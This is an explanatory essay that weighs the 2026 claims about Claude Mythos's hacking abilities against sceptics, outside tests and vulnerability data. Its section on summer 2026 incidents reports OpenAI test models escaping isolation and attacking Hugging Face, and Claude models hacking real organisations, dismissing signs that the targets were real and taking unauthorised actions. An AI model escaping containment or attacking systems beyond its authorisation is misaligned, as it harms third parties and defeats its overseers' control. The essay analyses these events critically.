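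Later results showed that AI progress had not stalled. Within ten months, another OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and METR's time horizons had grown faster than before. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5's poor reception affected policy. Transformer predicted that policymakers would adopt the view that progress was slowing, and Sacks and Krishnan were making arguments that fit that view. But Sacks already opposed strict rules for AI, so his post can't show that the launch changed his mind.

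### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos

Eight months later the argument was about a model that seemed too capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (security flaws in software). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

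Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools. It did not plan to offer the model to the public, because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. Anthropic said in the announcement that it eventually wanted to make models of this class widely available.

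*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that this ability was one of the main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview.

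The "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities were partly an extrapolation. Outside experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and Carlini and colleagues assumed the rest would be similar. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so they withheld the details and conceded that this made some claims difficult to verify. They also published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, which would later prove that Anthropic had held certain reports in April, but not that the flaws in them were real or serious.

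Other people soon claimed more than Anthropic had. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens by stating that Anthropic had built an AI that "can break into almost any computer on Earth". Finding some flaws in every major operating system falls well short of that, because many flaws only let an attacker crash a machine, or are useful only to someone who already has access to it. The summary also reports that Anthropic thought the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the company's announcement.

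A column published by the law firm Paul, Weiss treated the arrival of a model "too powerful for public release" as enough reason to stop talking about AI hype. That reasoning is circular, because sceptics were disputing the developer's judgment of its own model.

### The charge that the warning was marketing

Sceptics had a precedent in GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for things like fake news. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the next nine months, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model in November.

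Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Dario Amodei and other founders of Anthropic had helped write the GPT-2 announcement. He accused them of running the same play, "scare, hype, release", for seven years. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he had called Mythos only incrementally better than recent models and wrote that "to a certain degree" people had been played. He objected mainly to the urgency of the warning, and still thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation.

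The GPT-2 comparison has limits. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* reports that Anthropic did release a safer version, Claude Fable 5, to the public, but the company had said in April that it hoped to do something like this. A company would delay a model and then release it if it were staging a marketing stunt, but also if it needed time to build safeguards. The kind of evidence available also differs. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about what people might do with fluent text, whereas the makers of Firefox and other software could check whether Mythos had found real flaws in their code.

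Yann LeCun dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion", according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. His accusation differs from Marcus's, because people who delude themselves believe what they say. LeCun was responding to the AI security company AISLE, which had claimed that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had presented. Marcus made a similar point but acknowledged that those models had worked on a simplified version of the task.

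The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that AI had been finding software flaws for years. He compared two models' scores on the security benchmark CyberGym, 83.1% for Mythos and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Mythos therefore failed about half as often, a bigger difference than the scores may suggest. More importantly, CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of a flaw. It doesn't require a full exploit, so it doesn't measure the skill that worried Anthropic most.

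Some independent experts found the warning reasonable. The software developer Simon Willison thought the risks "really are credible" and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also took the capability seriously, according to Fortune (2026). He worried that openly available models with such skills could be even more dangerous, because users can remove their safeguards. If he is right, Anthropic's caution could only delay the danger.

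### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

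Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the interval calculation used earlier for Eugene Goostman gives a range of about 11% to 60%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

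Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested the model on any hardened networks, so the article presented an uncertainty as a negative result. A reader would have rated Mythos's abilities lower than the evidence justified.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most thorough review of the public evidence. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

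Some people had thought the two models were equal because some tests used an early version of Mythos and others were too easy to show a difference. Epoch AI's result contradicts the view that Mythos was merely incremental. The fairly small gap between the two companies' models also gives some support to what Sacks wrote in 2025 about competition.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than those tools.

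The security expert Bruce Schneier overstated this doubt in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's evidence leaves that question open. Epoch AI also found that Mythos raised fewer false alarms, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of work.

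### How many of the flaws were real

Anthropic published more data on 22 May in its *Project Glasswing* update (2026), which reports that Mythos had found 6,202 flaws it rated high-severity or critical in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Later that year, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, which also includes severity ratings from the software's maintainers. Confidence in Mythos's own severity ratings fell as more people checked them.

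| When | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 198 of the model's reports | Experts gave exactly the same severity rating to 89% |
| May 2026 | 1,752 flaws it rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical |
| About five months after launch | Flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |

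The measures differ, so they don't form a strict trend, but the April sample clearly made the ratings look more reliable than they were. The claim of "thousands" still holds. If 90.6% of the 6,202 flaws were real and maintainers agreed with Claude's high ratings about 56% of the time (51.3/91.5), roughly 3,150 would be serious. This estimate assumes that the flaws people have checked are typical of the rest, and it excludes those Anthropic's partners found in their own software.

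Sceptics also pointed to the small number of fixes. Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. However, Anthropic had told maintainers about fewer than 10% of the findings, because people had to check each one first. The low figure is therefore better evidence that too few people are available to check and repair software than that the flaws don't exist.

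Garrity found problems with Anthropic's records. The company's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, more than twice as many as its ledger did, and the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixes. These problems justify Schneier's complaint that outsiders had to take too much on trust. Garrity still called tools like Claude "incredibly valuable" for discovering vulnerabilities.

### The incidents of summer 2026

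On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report a month later, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models had also got into OpenAI's internal systems.

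Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reported that the models "broke out" of their test environment. OpenAI's models did, but by Anthropic's account the Claude models used a connection that was already open and did not deliberately try to escape. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) avoided this mistake in its opening line, which said only that the models had hacked into other organisations during testing.

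Anthropic's first account erred in the other direction. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, because it thought the models had believed their targets were simulated. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that interpretation. It now thought the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

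The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

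Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Meta reported that its own models had also hacked real systems in testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in August AISI reported an incident of its own, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. This time, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

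The Claude incidents are weak evidence for the claims Anthropic made in April, because the models used only basic hacking techniques in the three incidents the company first described. Anthropic had mainly warned that people would misuse such models, but these incidents point to a different danger, since the models caused harm while companies were testing them and nobody had asked them to attack those targets.

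### What a company's motives can show

An AI company can gain from alarming claims. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, quotes LeCun as saying that chief executives have "a vested interest" in their products seeming powerful. LeCun was discussing predictions of job losses, but a frightening report about hacking can also impress customers and investors. Fear may also lead to rules that burden smaller rivals more than the company that raised the alarm, which critics call regulatory capture.

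LeCun had already made that charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI carried out with almost no human oversight and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into restricting open models. The Glasswing announcement gives this charge less support because it proposed no particular law. In September, though, Anthropic cited the difficulty of testing models reliably as one reason to support pacing the development of advanced AI.

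There is little evidence that Mythos changed public opinion on regulation. Support for more regulation barely changed between Annenberg's surveys before and after the launch, and even a large rise would not have shown that Mythos caused it.

A motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is a big leap in hacking. The reader expects the company to issue a warning 90% of the time if the leap is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the chance of a real leap should rise to

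(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%.

If the reader thinks the company would be just as likely to issue the warning whether or not there was a leap, the warning isn't evidence and the chance of a leap stays at 30%. It should fall below 30% only if a company is more likely to issue the warning when there is no leap. So even a reader who completely distrusted Anthropic had no reason to conclude that Mythos was ordinary, but did have a reason to wait to hear from AISI and Epoch AI.

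Some critics argued that a company that believed its own warnings would stop building such models. But Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capabilities soon, and a company that expects this might sincerely think it better to reach them first and help defenders prepare. That justification is debatable, but it isn't proof of bad faith. Withholding the model also cost Anthropic sales, although the publicity may have been worth more.

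Several sceptics had interests of their own. AISLE and VulnCheck sell security products, and LeCun has a start-up that pursues a different approach to AI. Their claims need checking too, though some held up well, including VulnCheck's findings about severity ratings.

Companies also benefit from reassuring people. In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as mainly operational failures. That description suited the company, but further investigation showed that it was too generous, and Anthropic later withdrew it. A reader who distrusted only the company's alarming statements would have accepted this one.
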